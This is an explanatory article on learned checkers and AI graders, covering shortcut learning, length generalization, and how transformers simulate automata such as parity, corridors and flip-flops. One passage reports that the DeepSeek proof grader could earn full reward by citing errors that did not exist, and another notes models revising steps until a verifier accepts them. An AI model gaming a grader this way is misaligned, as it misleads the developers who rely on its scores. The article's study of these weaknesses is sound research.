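# Shortcut solutions and length-generalization failures in learned checkers

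## What is a learned checker, and what counts as a shortcut?

A learned checker is a neural network trained on examples to judge whether an output is correct. The output might be a mathematical proof, a software change or an answer to a question, and the examples are earlier outputs labelled with verdicts. A conventional checking program applies a test written by a programmer, using the same instructions for short and long inputs. A learned checker applies a rule that training selected because it gives the right verdicts on the training examples. Many different rules can do that, and some of them go wrong on inputs that are longer than the training examples or built differently. Researchers discuss this problem as "shortcut learning" and "length generalization", and much of what they know about its mechanism comes from small artificial tasks.

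### Checkers and graders

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a verifier as a function h that takes a problem x₀ and a list of reasoning steps x₁, …, x_t. It returns YES if the last step follows legitimately from everything before it, and NO otherwise. To check a whole solution, one runs h on the first step, then on the first two steps, and so on. The solution passes if every run returns YES, and the first NO marks the first faulty step. Many checkers are coarser and return a single verdict on the whole output.

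A grader is a learned checker built from a large language model and used to score the outputs of other models. The literature also calls graders reward models, verifiers or judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) distinguishes reward models, which are trained to return a number, from general-purpose language models acting as judges, and calls both "weak verifiers" because they are better than chance but imperfect. A judge can score one output, choose between two, or rank several (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*).

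Much of the demand for graders comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that needs a score for every output the model produces. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or run code against tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks in which a model acts over many steps often allow no such exact check. A grader can score these outputs, though its score is a proxy for what the developers want. Yang and colleagues add that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, grow longer. Developers therefore have the most reason to use a grader when outputs are long. They often give the grader a rubric, a written list of criteria c₁, …, c_K. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A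 Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the reward for a response y to a prompt x as the weighted sum Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where s is the grader's score on one criterion and w_k is that criterion's weight.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues describe how the company DeepSeek trained a language model to grade mathematical proofs. Mathematicians first scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader was then trained to write an analysis of each proof followed by its own score s′. When the analysis had the required format, the grader earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score. The finished grader's scores became the reward for training a second model to write proofs.

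Researchers also use graders to choose among candidate answers. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 candidate proofs, generated 64 verification analyses of each, and refined the proofs with the highest average scores. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a tournament in which a language model compares candidates in pairs, then uses its remaining comparisons on the early leaders.

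Learned checkers are also used to oversee work that people cannot read in full. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained because AI systems were producing more code than people could inspect thoroughly. By October 2025 it was handling over 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. When OpenAI's coding agent had written the whole change, 46% of the reviewer's comments led the author to alter the code, compared with 53% for human-written changes. These percentages measure how often comments were useful, not how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

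### How a transformer processes a sequence

Most large language models, and hence most graders, are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts.

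The first part is attention. For each position in the text, the layer scores how well that position matches every other position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The weights can concentrate on a single token, which retrieves that token's content, or spread evenly, which gives an average over everything so far. The second part is a small feedforward network, which transforms each position's vector separately.

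One design feature that matters for checking is depth, the number of layers that a network applies in sequence. Designers fix the depth when they build the network. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves. A sequence of ten tokens and a sequence of ten thousand pass through the same number of layers, with all positions processed in parallel. Recurrent networks, the older design, process one token after another, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the input. Vaswani and colleagues presented the parallelism as an advantage because it makes training much faster.

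The other feature is the positional encoding. A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the designers add a signal to each token that encodes its position. Vaswani and colleagues chose sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, partly because they thought these might let the model handle sequences longer than any in training.

### Parity as a checking task

Plenty of checking comes down to following some state through a sequence of changes: the value of a variable through a program, say, or the assumptions in force through a proof. The simplest mathematical model of this is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. If q_t is the state after t symbols and σ_t is the t-th symbol, then

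q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where δ is the rule. An automaton used as a checker also needs a map from final states to verdicts.

The parity automaton determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. It has two states, 0 for "even so far" and 1 for "odd so far", and it starts in state 0. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, so δ(q, 0) = q. Reading a 1 flips it, so δ(q, 1) = 1 − q. The automaton runs as follows on the string 10110010.

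| Step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The final state is 0, and the string does contain an even number of 1s, namely four.

Now let the string be the log of a light switch, where 1 means someone toggled the switch and 0 means nobody did. The checker must decide whether the log contains an even number of toggles. The answer is YES when the automaton ends in state 0, which is also when the switch is back where it started. This check can be written in one line of code, but it is useful for research for two reasons. Changing any single entry reverses the answer, so a checker must use every entry, and the right answer is known for logs of every length.

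Two different kinds of network can solve it. A recurrent network can copy the automaton by storing the current state and updating it at each entry. It then needs to learn only four transitions, one for each pair of state and symbol, and the four-entry log 0101 uses all of them. If the network has learned them exactly, a log of a thousand entries requires no other transitions, though the network must perform a thousand updates one after another.

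*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can do the job in a single layer. Attention spreads its weight evenly over the log, which gives the share of 1s. For the string above, that share is 4/8, which amounts to a count of four when the length is known to be eight. The feedforward part then converts the count into a verdict of even or odd. The transformer never computes the states in the bottom row of the table. Because the standard components of a feedforward network have no built-in way to tell odd from even, the network in Liu and colleagues' construction has to memorize the answer for each count. A log of eight requires nine entries, for counts from 0 to 8, and a log of a thousand requires 1,001.

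### Two senses of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues call the counting solution a shortcut because of its depth. They define a shortcut to an automaton as a family of networks, one for each input length T, that reproduces the automaton's states exactly on every input while the depth grows more slowly than T. A network could meet this definition by storing the answer to every possible input, but for strings of 100 bits that would take 2¹⁰⁰ entries. They therefore concentrate on shortcuts whose other dimensions grow no faster than a polynomial in T, and prove that these exist for every finite automaton. A shortcut in this computational sense can be perfectly correct, as counting with a complete table is.

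"Shortcut" is more commonly used in a statistical sense, where it means a fault. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under different conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognize cows by the grass they stand on. In another case from the paper, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

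In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. A conventional test set could not have exposed this, since it comes from the same source as the training data and the location rule works there too.

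The DeepSeek grader had a related weakness. Its training reward depended on the score it gave a proof, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while citing errors that did not exist. Shao and colleagues trained a second grader to check whether the cited errors were real, and added its rating to the reward. The second grader's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the first grader's scores stayed the same.

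A computational shortcut becomes a statistical one when training fills in only part of it, or as Liu and colleagues put it, "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". Suppose the training logs have 100 entries, each with an even chance of being a toggle. More than 99% of such logs contain between 35 and 65 toggles, and a log with only ten would almost certainly not appear among a million. Training therefore determines the middle of the count table but not the ends. The network is right on nearly every log like those in training, but training gives it no basis for judging a log with ten toggles. The shortcut is vulnerable because it relies on a count, which takes many values, some of them rare, whereas the running state has only two values, both common.

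Training data that covered every count would prevent the change at that length, and so would a component that directly computes whether the count is odd or even. Not all statistical shortcuts start out this way. For example, a network that detects grass has not compressed any sequential process.

### Greater length and different structure

Length generalization means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) describes the setup as training on inputs of length at most L and testing on longer ones. Length generalization is one case of the wider problem of distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) calls length generalization a canonical example of generalization beyond the training distribution.

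An input can also be unfamiliar without being longer. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. They trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30. Outside the trained range, accuracy was no better than guessing. The number of ones determines how many times the state flips, which Anil and colleagues consider the more relevant measure of length for transformers.

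For a counting network trained on logs like these, a log of 30 entries with 25 toggles has a familiar length but an unfamiliar count. If a log has 60 entries and 15 toggles, the count is familiar, but half the entries are at positions that never occurred in training, and evenly spread attention returns 15/60 instead of 15/30. In random logs, length and count increase together, because doubling the length roughly doubles the number of toggles. A drop in accuracy on longer random logs is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Liu and colleagues tested shifted toggle rates and longer strings separately.

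The same distinctions apply to graders, and the theory offers little protection against either change. In the simplest setting that Balcan and colleagues analyse, a finite family H of verifiers contains a perfect one, and the learner picks any verifier in H that fits all the training examples. Given (1/ε)(log|H| + log(1/δ)) examples, the chosen verifier has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidate verifiers, 1% error and 99% confidence, about 1,840 examples are enough. But the guarantee covers only new reasoning traces from the same distribution as the training traces. Balcan and colleagues point out that ordinary use can break this condition, because if a model keeps revising a rejected step until the verifier accepts, the final trace may no longer resemble anything in the training data.

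Tests of graders raise the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues list seven earlier benchmarks for language model judges, with average output lengths from 94 to 446 tokens. The outputs in their own benchmark average about 9,250 tokens, and judging them involves questions that rarely arise with short answers, such as whether one section is consistent with another. A judge's results on the earlier benchmarks therefore come from outputs that differ in both length and structure from those in the new benchmark.

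## How can a few layers replace a long chain of steps?

A single layer can check a log of toggles because their order doesn't matter, so the network only needs to count them. Order does matter in most processes that a checker might have to follow. Liu and colleagues nevertheless prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with far fewer layers than steps, and that for many automata the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the input. Their constructions give the right state after every step of every input of the chosen length, so a solution can be shallow without being defective.

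### Combining moves in groups

A robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Its log is a string of moves, R for right and L for left, and a move into an end wall has no effect. The robot starts in cell 1, and a checker has to decide whether the robot finishes in cell 2. Following the log RRLRRRLL one move at a time gives these positions.

| Step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
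|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | – | R | R | L | R | R | R | L | L |
| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The robot finishes in cell 2. At step 6 it runs into the right-hand wall and stays in cell 4. The order of the moves matters. Starting from cell 1, RL brings the robot back to cell 1, but LR leaves it in cell 2 because the wall blocks the L.

Following the log this way takes eight updates, and each needs the result of the one before. Liu and colleagues avoid this dependence by treating every move as a function, a rule that gives a destination for each starting cell. R sends cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 to cells 2, 3, 4 and 4, written (2, 3, 4, 4), and L is (1, 1, 2, 3). Applying one function after another produces another function of the same kind, so R followed by R is (3, 4, 4, 4).

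The functions have to stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way. Combining the first two and then the third gives the same result as combining the last two and then putting the first in front. This property, called associativity, lets a network combine moves 7 and 8 without knowing where the robot is after move 6. The network can do all the combinations within a round at the same time, so eight moves take three rounds.

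| Round | Steps covered | Moves | Destinations from cells 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | RR | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| 1 | 3–4 | LR | 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 5–6 | RR | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| 1 | 7–8 | LL | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1–4 | RRLR | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 5–8 | RRLL | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 1–8 | RRLRRRLL | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The last row agrees with the step-by-step answer. It also shows that the robot would have finished in cell 2 from any starting cell.

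Each round doubles the number of moves that a function covers, so a thousand moves need 10 rounds and a million need 20. This speed requires the network to work out a destination for every starting cell, because a block in the middle of the log doesn't show where the robot was when the block began. But the list of destinations has four entries however many moves the block covers, so the same method works for any automaton with a fixed number of states.

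Liu and colleagues require the network to output the state after every step, not only the last one. The network can do this by combining moves in overlapping blocks. In round 1, each position combines its own move with the move one place back. In round 2, it combines its result with the result two places back, and in round 3 with the result four places back. Position 5, for instance, covers steps 4–5 after the first round, steps 2–5 after the second and steps 1–5 after the third. Attention suits this method because it can concentrate its weight on a single earlier position and copy what is there.

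Their first theorem states that a transformer can reproduce any finite automaton on inputs of length T with depth O(log T), meaning at most a fixed multiple of log T. If |Q| is the number of states, the vectors and the attention outputs need a size of O(|Q|), enough for a list with one entry per state. The feedforward part needs a width of O(|Q|²). To see why a square is enough, write the destination from state i under f followed by g as

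g(f(i)) = Σ_j [f(i) = j] · g(j),

where the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum has one term for every state j that the automaton might pass through, and there is one such sum for every starting state i.

None of these widths depends on T. Cruder ways to save layers need widths that grow with T. For example, a network could handle √T steps in each of √T layers by storing the outcome of every possible block of √T moves. For a log of 10,000 moves, it would need 100 layers, each with a width on the order of 2¹⁰⁰.

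One limit of the theorem for checking is that the number of layers needed grows with log T, while a finished network has a fixed number. If each round takes one layer, six layers cover 64 steps and 16 layers cover 65,536. The theorem therefore provides a network for each length, but it doesn't imply that a network trained at one length will work at another.

The other limit is the number of states, which can become unmanageable much sooner than the number of steps. A program with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 possible states, so |Q|² is about a million. A program with thirty has about a billion states. A checker that has to follow everything in a long program or proof would need a more compact method than a list with an entry for every state, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

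### Counters and memories

Parity needs one layer at any length, so logarithmic depth is not always necessary. Liu and colleagues found that it is also unnecessary for a large class of automata, called solvable. For every automaton in this class, their second theorem gives transformers whose depth depends on the automaton but not on the length of the input.

The proof relies on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes. It shows that any finite automaton can be built from simple memories and reversible machines that can't be broken down further, roughly as a whole number can be factored into primes. In a solvable automaton, the reversible machines are all counters. Every automaton with four or fewer states is solvable, and so is a corridor of any length.

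These counters are modular, meaning they add up their inputs and keep only the remainder after dividing by some number n. Parity is the case n = 2. One transformer layer can act as a modular counter by spreading its attention evenly, as in the toggle log example.

The simplest memory is the flip-flop, a one-bit store that holds the last value written to it. Its inputs are "write 0", "write 1" and "keep". One layer is enough here too, but attention has to work differently. Each "write" gets a score that rises with its position in the log, and each "keep" gets a very low score. Nearly all the attention weight then falls on the most recent "write", so the layer can copy its value in one step, however long ago it occurred.

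The original automaton can be rebuilt by connecting these parts in a cascade, where each part reads the input and the states of the parts before it. A simple example is a light with a toggle switch and a separate OFF button. OFF cancels the effect of earlier toggles, so counting all the toggles is no longer enough. But we can split the light into a counter and a memory. The counter records whether the number of toggles so far is even (0) or odd (1), and pressing OFF doesn't change it. The memory stores the counter's value at the last press of OFF. The light is on exactly when the two values differ.

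| Step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | – | toggle | toggle | toggle | OFF | toggle | nothing | toggle | toggle |
| Counter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A transformer can do this in two layers, however long the log is. The first layer computes the counter row at all positions in parallel. The second finds the latest OFF, copies the counter value from there and compares it with the current one.

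It does need a wider feedforward part, because the counter must output the right remainder for every possible total. This adds a term proportional to T to the width in the second theorem. Liu and colleagues point out that this term disappears if the network includes units that compute a sine, because a sine wave repeats at regular intervals, as remainders do.

The second theorem shows that fixed-depth solutions exist, but it gives much less reason to think anyone could build them by following the proof. The depth is O(|Q|² log |Q|), and one term in the width is |Q| raised to the power O(2^|Q|). For an automaton with nine states, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, these are about 257 and 9⁵¹². The Krohn–Rhodes theorem also guarantees that a decomposition exists without giving a procedure for finding it. Networks of ordinary size can use fixed-depth solutions only for automata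 whose solutions are much smaller than these bounds.

### The corridor in two layers

The robot's corridor has a shortcut that a transformer can implement with two layers, however long the corridor or the log. Liu and colleagues prove this in their third theorem, which covers what they call a gridworld, a line of n cells with a wall at each end.

The first layer ignores the walls and computes a running total, adding 1 for each R and subtracting 1 for each L. For the log RRLRRRLL, the totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2. The final total of 2 would put the robot two cells to the right of its starting point, in cell 3. The robot actually ends in cell 2, because the wall blocked its move at step 6.

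The second layer corrects for this by finding the robot's most recent visit to a wall. After step 6 the robot was in cell 4, at the right-hand wall. Since then the total has fallen by two, so the robot must be in cell 2, whatever happened before step 6.

The network can tell from the totals when the robot was at a wall, without already knowing its position. It searches backwards from step 8 until the totals span three, the number of moves from one wall to the other. Going backwards, the totals are 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the search stops at step 3. The lowest total in this stretch is 1, at step 3, and the highest is 4, at step 6. A net climb of three brings the robot to the right-hand wall from any cell, so it must have been in cell 4 after step 6. The later totals never rise above that peak or fall three below it, so neither wall can have cancelled a move since. The same argument works in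 reverse for the left-hand wall. For positions early in the log, one can record the starting cell by imagining a few moves before the log begins, such as LLL for a robot that starts in cell 1.

This construction needs vectors of a fixed size, an attention width of O(n) and a feedforward width of O(T). It also assumes max-pooling, which takes the largest of several numbers and is not a standard part of a transformer. Without it, the feedforward part must be either exponentially wide in n or about log n layers deep. Even so, the corridor shows that the general bounds can vastly overestimate what a particular task requires.

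### Where fixed depth runs out

This treatment doesn't work for some automata. In one example, there are five cups in a row with a ball under one of them. Each log entry describes a rearrangement of the cups, and the checker has to work out where the ball ends up. Logarithmic depth is still enough, because the checker can combine rearrangements in rounds. But if the allowed moves can together produce every possible rearrangement, the automaton is not solvable. This is because the 60 even permutations of the cups, the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, form an indivisible reversible machine that isn't a counter. Liu and colleagues give 60 as the smallest number of states for a non-solvable automaton, but this one needs only five, one for each place the ball could be.

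Whether a cleverer fixed-depth network could follow the ball depends on an old question about circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute with 0s and 1s. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines the two classes of problems involved. TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. A threshold gate can read any number of inputs and checks whether enough of them are 1. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes TC⁰ equivalently using majority gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

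TC⁰ circuits have powerful gates but a fixed number of layers, while NC¹ circuits have only small gates but gain layers slowly as the input grows. A fixed-depth transformer resembles a TC⁰ circuit, since attention can sum over the whole input in one layer. Combining functions in pairs resembles an NC¹ circuit. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers expect that the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it either way.

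The five cups matter because of a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states it this way: computing the product of a string of elements from any fixed finite non-solvable group is NC¹-complete, which means that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into this form. A fixed-depth threshold circuit that could follow the cups at every length would therefore solve everything in NC¹, making TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. Liu and colleagues' fourth theorem extends this to transformers. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with fixed depth, polynomial width and numbers of O(log T) bits can reproduce a non-solvable automaton on long enough inputs.

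Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ appears to have remained an open question in late 2026, even as AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory. In September, *Ceiling of a Task* treated the hardness of these products for fixed-depth threshold circuits as an assumption. The list of OpenAI's results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), dated October 7, contains 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, and none of them concerns TC⁰ versus NC¹. The lower bounds that Aaronson (2026) reported on November 25 in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* include results on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, but none on this question.

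The most relevant of the November results is the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of problems about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not supply a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, because circuits restricted to algebra could be much weaker than ordinary ones.

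The answer would have limited bearing on existing networks, because the fourth theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit while the depth stays fixed. At any particular length, a network with enough layers can follow the cups exactly. A hundred rearrangements take seven rounds, and thirty rounds would cover about a billion. If the classes differ, the theorem rules out a single fixed-depth design whose width grows only polynomially with input length. For a task of this kind, a grader's depth limits how long a log it can follow exactly in a single pass.

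The theorem is only about reproducing an automaton without mistakes, so it also allows a network to be right on most inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* goes further and uses its assumption about worst-case inputs to derive a limit on how often fixed-depth threshold circuits can be right on average-case inputs.

### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Training might fail here because finding a Krohn–Rhodes decomposition requires a search, and some closely related problems are extremely hard in the worst case. Liu and colleagues tested this by training transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 19 automata, including counters, memories, corridors and the permutations of five objects.

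Every training example was a random sequence of 100 symbols together with the state after each symbol. The networks had between 1 and 16 layers, far fewer than the 100 steps they had to reproduce. Liu and colleagues then measured their accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution.

Accuracy exceeded 99% for all 19 automata, including the non-solvable ones. The networks must have learned some rule that carries over to new sequences of the same length, because training covered too few sequences for memorization to explain this accuracy. Training used at most a million sequences, while even two symbols allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences of length 100. More complex automata needed deeper networks, as the theory would suggest.

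However, the 99% figure comes from the best of 20 training runs. Liu and colleagues reported the best run because they were testing whether training could find a shortcut at all, not how reliably it would. The training curves for parity and for permutations of five objects differ widely between runs, and in some cases accuracy fell as training continued, so a single run could easily have produced a much worse network. The experiment is good evidence that gradient-based training can find these solutions, but weak evidence about how often it does.

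The training examples were also unusually informative because they gave the correct state after each of the 100 steps. A learned checker typically receives only one verdict for a whole output. Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments that gave the networks less information. In the first, the networks saw only some feature of the state at each step, and two of the features used were answers to yes-or-no questions.

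| Automaton | What the network had to predict at each step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counter that returns to 0 after 3 | Whether the count is 0 | 99.9% |
| Corridor of nine cells | Whether the robot is at a wall | 100.0% |
| Permutations of five objects | Where the first object is | 99.6% |

So the networks didn't need labels that showed the full state, at least when a label followed every symbol. In the second experiment, the labels showed the full state of the five-object automaton but were missing at random steps. As the labels became sparser, the transformers often failed to find a good solution, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did well at every rate tested. This experiment is closer to training a checker on final verdicts, and its results give less reason for optimism about transformers.

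A network that scores just below 100% may have learned an exact solution with slightly imprecise weights, or a rule that fails on certain unusual sequences. Exact solutions exist for all 19 automata at this length, but no one can test a network on 10³⁰ sequences, so high accuracy on a random sample does not show whether the network has learned one. The same networks did much worse when Liu and colleagues changed the mix of symbols or lengthened the sequences, which suggests that at least some had not learned an exact solution.

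Liu and colleagues also looked inside a few of the networks. For one trained on the corridor, they plotted how much weight each position gave to earlier positions. An attention component in the first layer spread its weight evenly, as a running total requires. Two components in the fourth layer concentrated their weight on moments when the robot was at a wall, one for the left wall and one for the right. This matches the main idea of the two-layer construction, which is striking because nothing in the training data specified this method.

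The match is only partial. The wall detectors were in the fourth layer, so the network was not simply a copy of the two-layer design. Attention weights show which positions a layer draws on, but not what the feedforward parts then do with the information. Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their trained networks carry out the same computation as the constructions in the proofs, and they could interpret only a few simple models.

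This leaves a gap, because the shortcuts are not interchangeable. For parity, a network might count the toggles and look up the answer, or it might combine entries in pairs over seven rounds. Both methods can be exactly right on every log of 100 entries. The counting network is vulnerable to rare totals, but the pairing network only combines two functions, "flip" and "leave alone", and both are common in the training data. High accuracy on ordinary logs of 100 entries doesn't show which method a network uses.

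## Why do these solutions fail on longer or shifted inputs?

Testing a network on changed inputs gives some evidence of whether it counts toggles, combines them in pairs or does something else. In the main experiments so far, transformers that were nearly perfect on their training distribution lost accuracy on longer or differently mixed inputs, while older recurrent networks trained on the same tasks usually did not. At least four causes contribute, and a single long input can trigger all of them.

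### Counts missing from the training data

In random logs of 100 entries, the number of toggles averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Only about one log in 11 million has more than 75 toggles, so a counting network is unlikely to learn the right answer for a count of 76. The answers for nearby counts don't help, because the right answer alternates with each additional toggle.

Two simple changes make such counts common. Logs of 200 entries average 100 toggles, and all but about 3 in 10,000 have more than 75. Logs of 100 entries, each with a 90% chance of being a toggle, average 90, and nearly all have more than 75. A counting network should fail in both cases, even though only the first uses longer logs, while a recurrent network that has learned the four transitions should still work.

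Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on strings of 40 bits. They trained transformers on strings with equal chances of 0 and 1, then tested them on strings of the same length while varying the chance of a 1 from 5% to 95%. Accuracy dropped sharply as the chance moved away from 50%, while a recurrent LSTM stayed perfect at every setting. At the 95% setting, a typical string has 38 ones, and fewer than one in a billion training strings have that many.

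Liu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of 1s in the string, averaged over 25 training runs. The transformers did worse as the count moved away from those common in training, as the counting explanation predicts. However, they did worse on low counts than on high ones, which is odd because the training labels gave the state after every step, and every string passes through low counts before reaching higher ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had linked count to position. A count of five usually appears near the beginning of a training string, but in a test string with only five 1s, the count is still five at the end. Accuracy on low counts improved significantly when they trained networks with randomly shifted positions, which supports this explanation.

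These results fit counting better than pairing, but they don't prove that the networks count. A string that is 95% 1s also contains long runs of 1s, which are rare in the training data, so a network that processed strings in fixed blocks might fail on it too.

Developers training a grader can check whether their examples cover a range of lengths. If the explanation is right, the examples also need to cover a range of values of a quantity that the network computes internally and nobody has identified, which is much harder to check.

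### Positions beyond the training range

Longer strings also contain positions that never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues tested networks trained on strings of 40 symbols on parity and nested brackets, at lengths from 8 to 128. Transformer accuracy fell sharply beyond length 40, while the LSTM again made no errors.

To find out how much of the drop came from unfamiliar positions, Liu and colleagues trained other networks with a random number between 0 and 400 added to every position index. This training covered every position used in the test, but still included no string longer than 40. Accuracy on long strings was much better, though not perfect. Removing the positional encoding had a similar effect. This makes sense for parity, where order is irrelevant, but removing it also helped with brackets, where order matters, and they had no clear explanation for that. Even without positional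 encoding, a transformer that draws only on earlier positions gets some information about order, because later positions have more text to draw on.

Unfamiliar positions therefore explain much of the failure but not all of it. On parity, much of the rest could come from unfamiliar counts, which shifting the positions does not fix. A random log of 128 entries averages 64 toggles and almost always has more than 40, the most a training log could contain.

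The type of positional encoding also matters, and tests at the training length can be a poor guide to which type to use. On the corridor of nine cells, Liu and colleagues compared the usual sinusoidal encoding, made of sine and cosine waves, with a linear encoding, which grows in proportion to position. The two had similar accuracy at length 40, but the sinusoidal encoding was significantly less accurate at length 80. Position is even harder to handle in arithmetic, where a network has to match digits by their place in each number.

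### Finding the latest write

The flip-flop, a one-bit memory that holds the last value written to it, requires no counting. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used it to test whether a network can reliably retrieve the latest value in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*.

Each string in the test alternates between instructions and bits. The instructions are w for "write", r for "read" and i for "ignore". The network has to predict the bit after every "read", which must match the bit after the most recent "write". The bits after "ignore" are random distractions. In the string w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0, the final 0 is correct because the only "write" stored a 0. The string w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0 is invalid because the latest "write" stored a 1.

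All training and test strings had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions with their bits. In training, 80% of the randomly chosen instructions were "ignore", and the rest were split equally between "write" and "read". Liu and colleagues then tested the networks on new strings of this kind and on two sets with a different mix.

| Test strings | Share of "ignore" | Average writes per string | Reads tested |
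|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as training | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

Sparse strings require the network to look much further back than training does. In training, fewer than one "read" in 37,000 has its latest "write" more than 100 instructions earlier, but such gaps are common in sparse strings. Dense strings have short gaps but many outdated writes that the network could confuse with the latest one.

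The transformers made no errors on the training mix, apart from a few that had not trained properly. They made scattered errors on the sparse and dense strings, and these were hard to predict. Error rates differed widely between networks of the same design with different random starting weights, and even between stages of a single training run. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it used a twentieth of the training data and had 133,000 weights, compared with 19 million in the standard transformer.

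Liu and colleagues count anything below 100% accuracy as a failure, because a larger computation may depend on many such retrievals. If each retrieval independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, a check that needs 1,000 retrievals has a nearly 10% chance of at least one error. A perfect score on 26,508 reads can't rule out an error rate that low.

### Why attention misses its target

Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for this task at any given length, so the difficulty lies in which solution training finds. The results don't fit the simple explanation that the trained networks use only the last few symbols. The networks got most reads right even on sparse strings, and they made errors on dense strings, where the latest "write" is usually close by.

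One likely contributor is attention dilution. Attention gives each position a score s, and the position's weight is e^s divided by the sum of the same expression over all positions. Once training ends, the network's weights are fixed, and this limits how far apart the scores can be. Suppose that they must lie between −4 and 4. The best case for retrieving one item from T positions is a score of 4 for that item and −4 for everything else, which gives it a weight of

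e⁴ / (e⁴ + (T − 1)e⁻⁴).

| Positions | Highest possible weight on one item |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 3% |

The item's score doesn't change as the input gets longer, but it is weighed against the scores of more positions. A wider range of scores would delay the resulting decline without preventing it.

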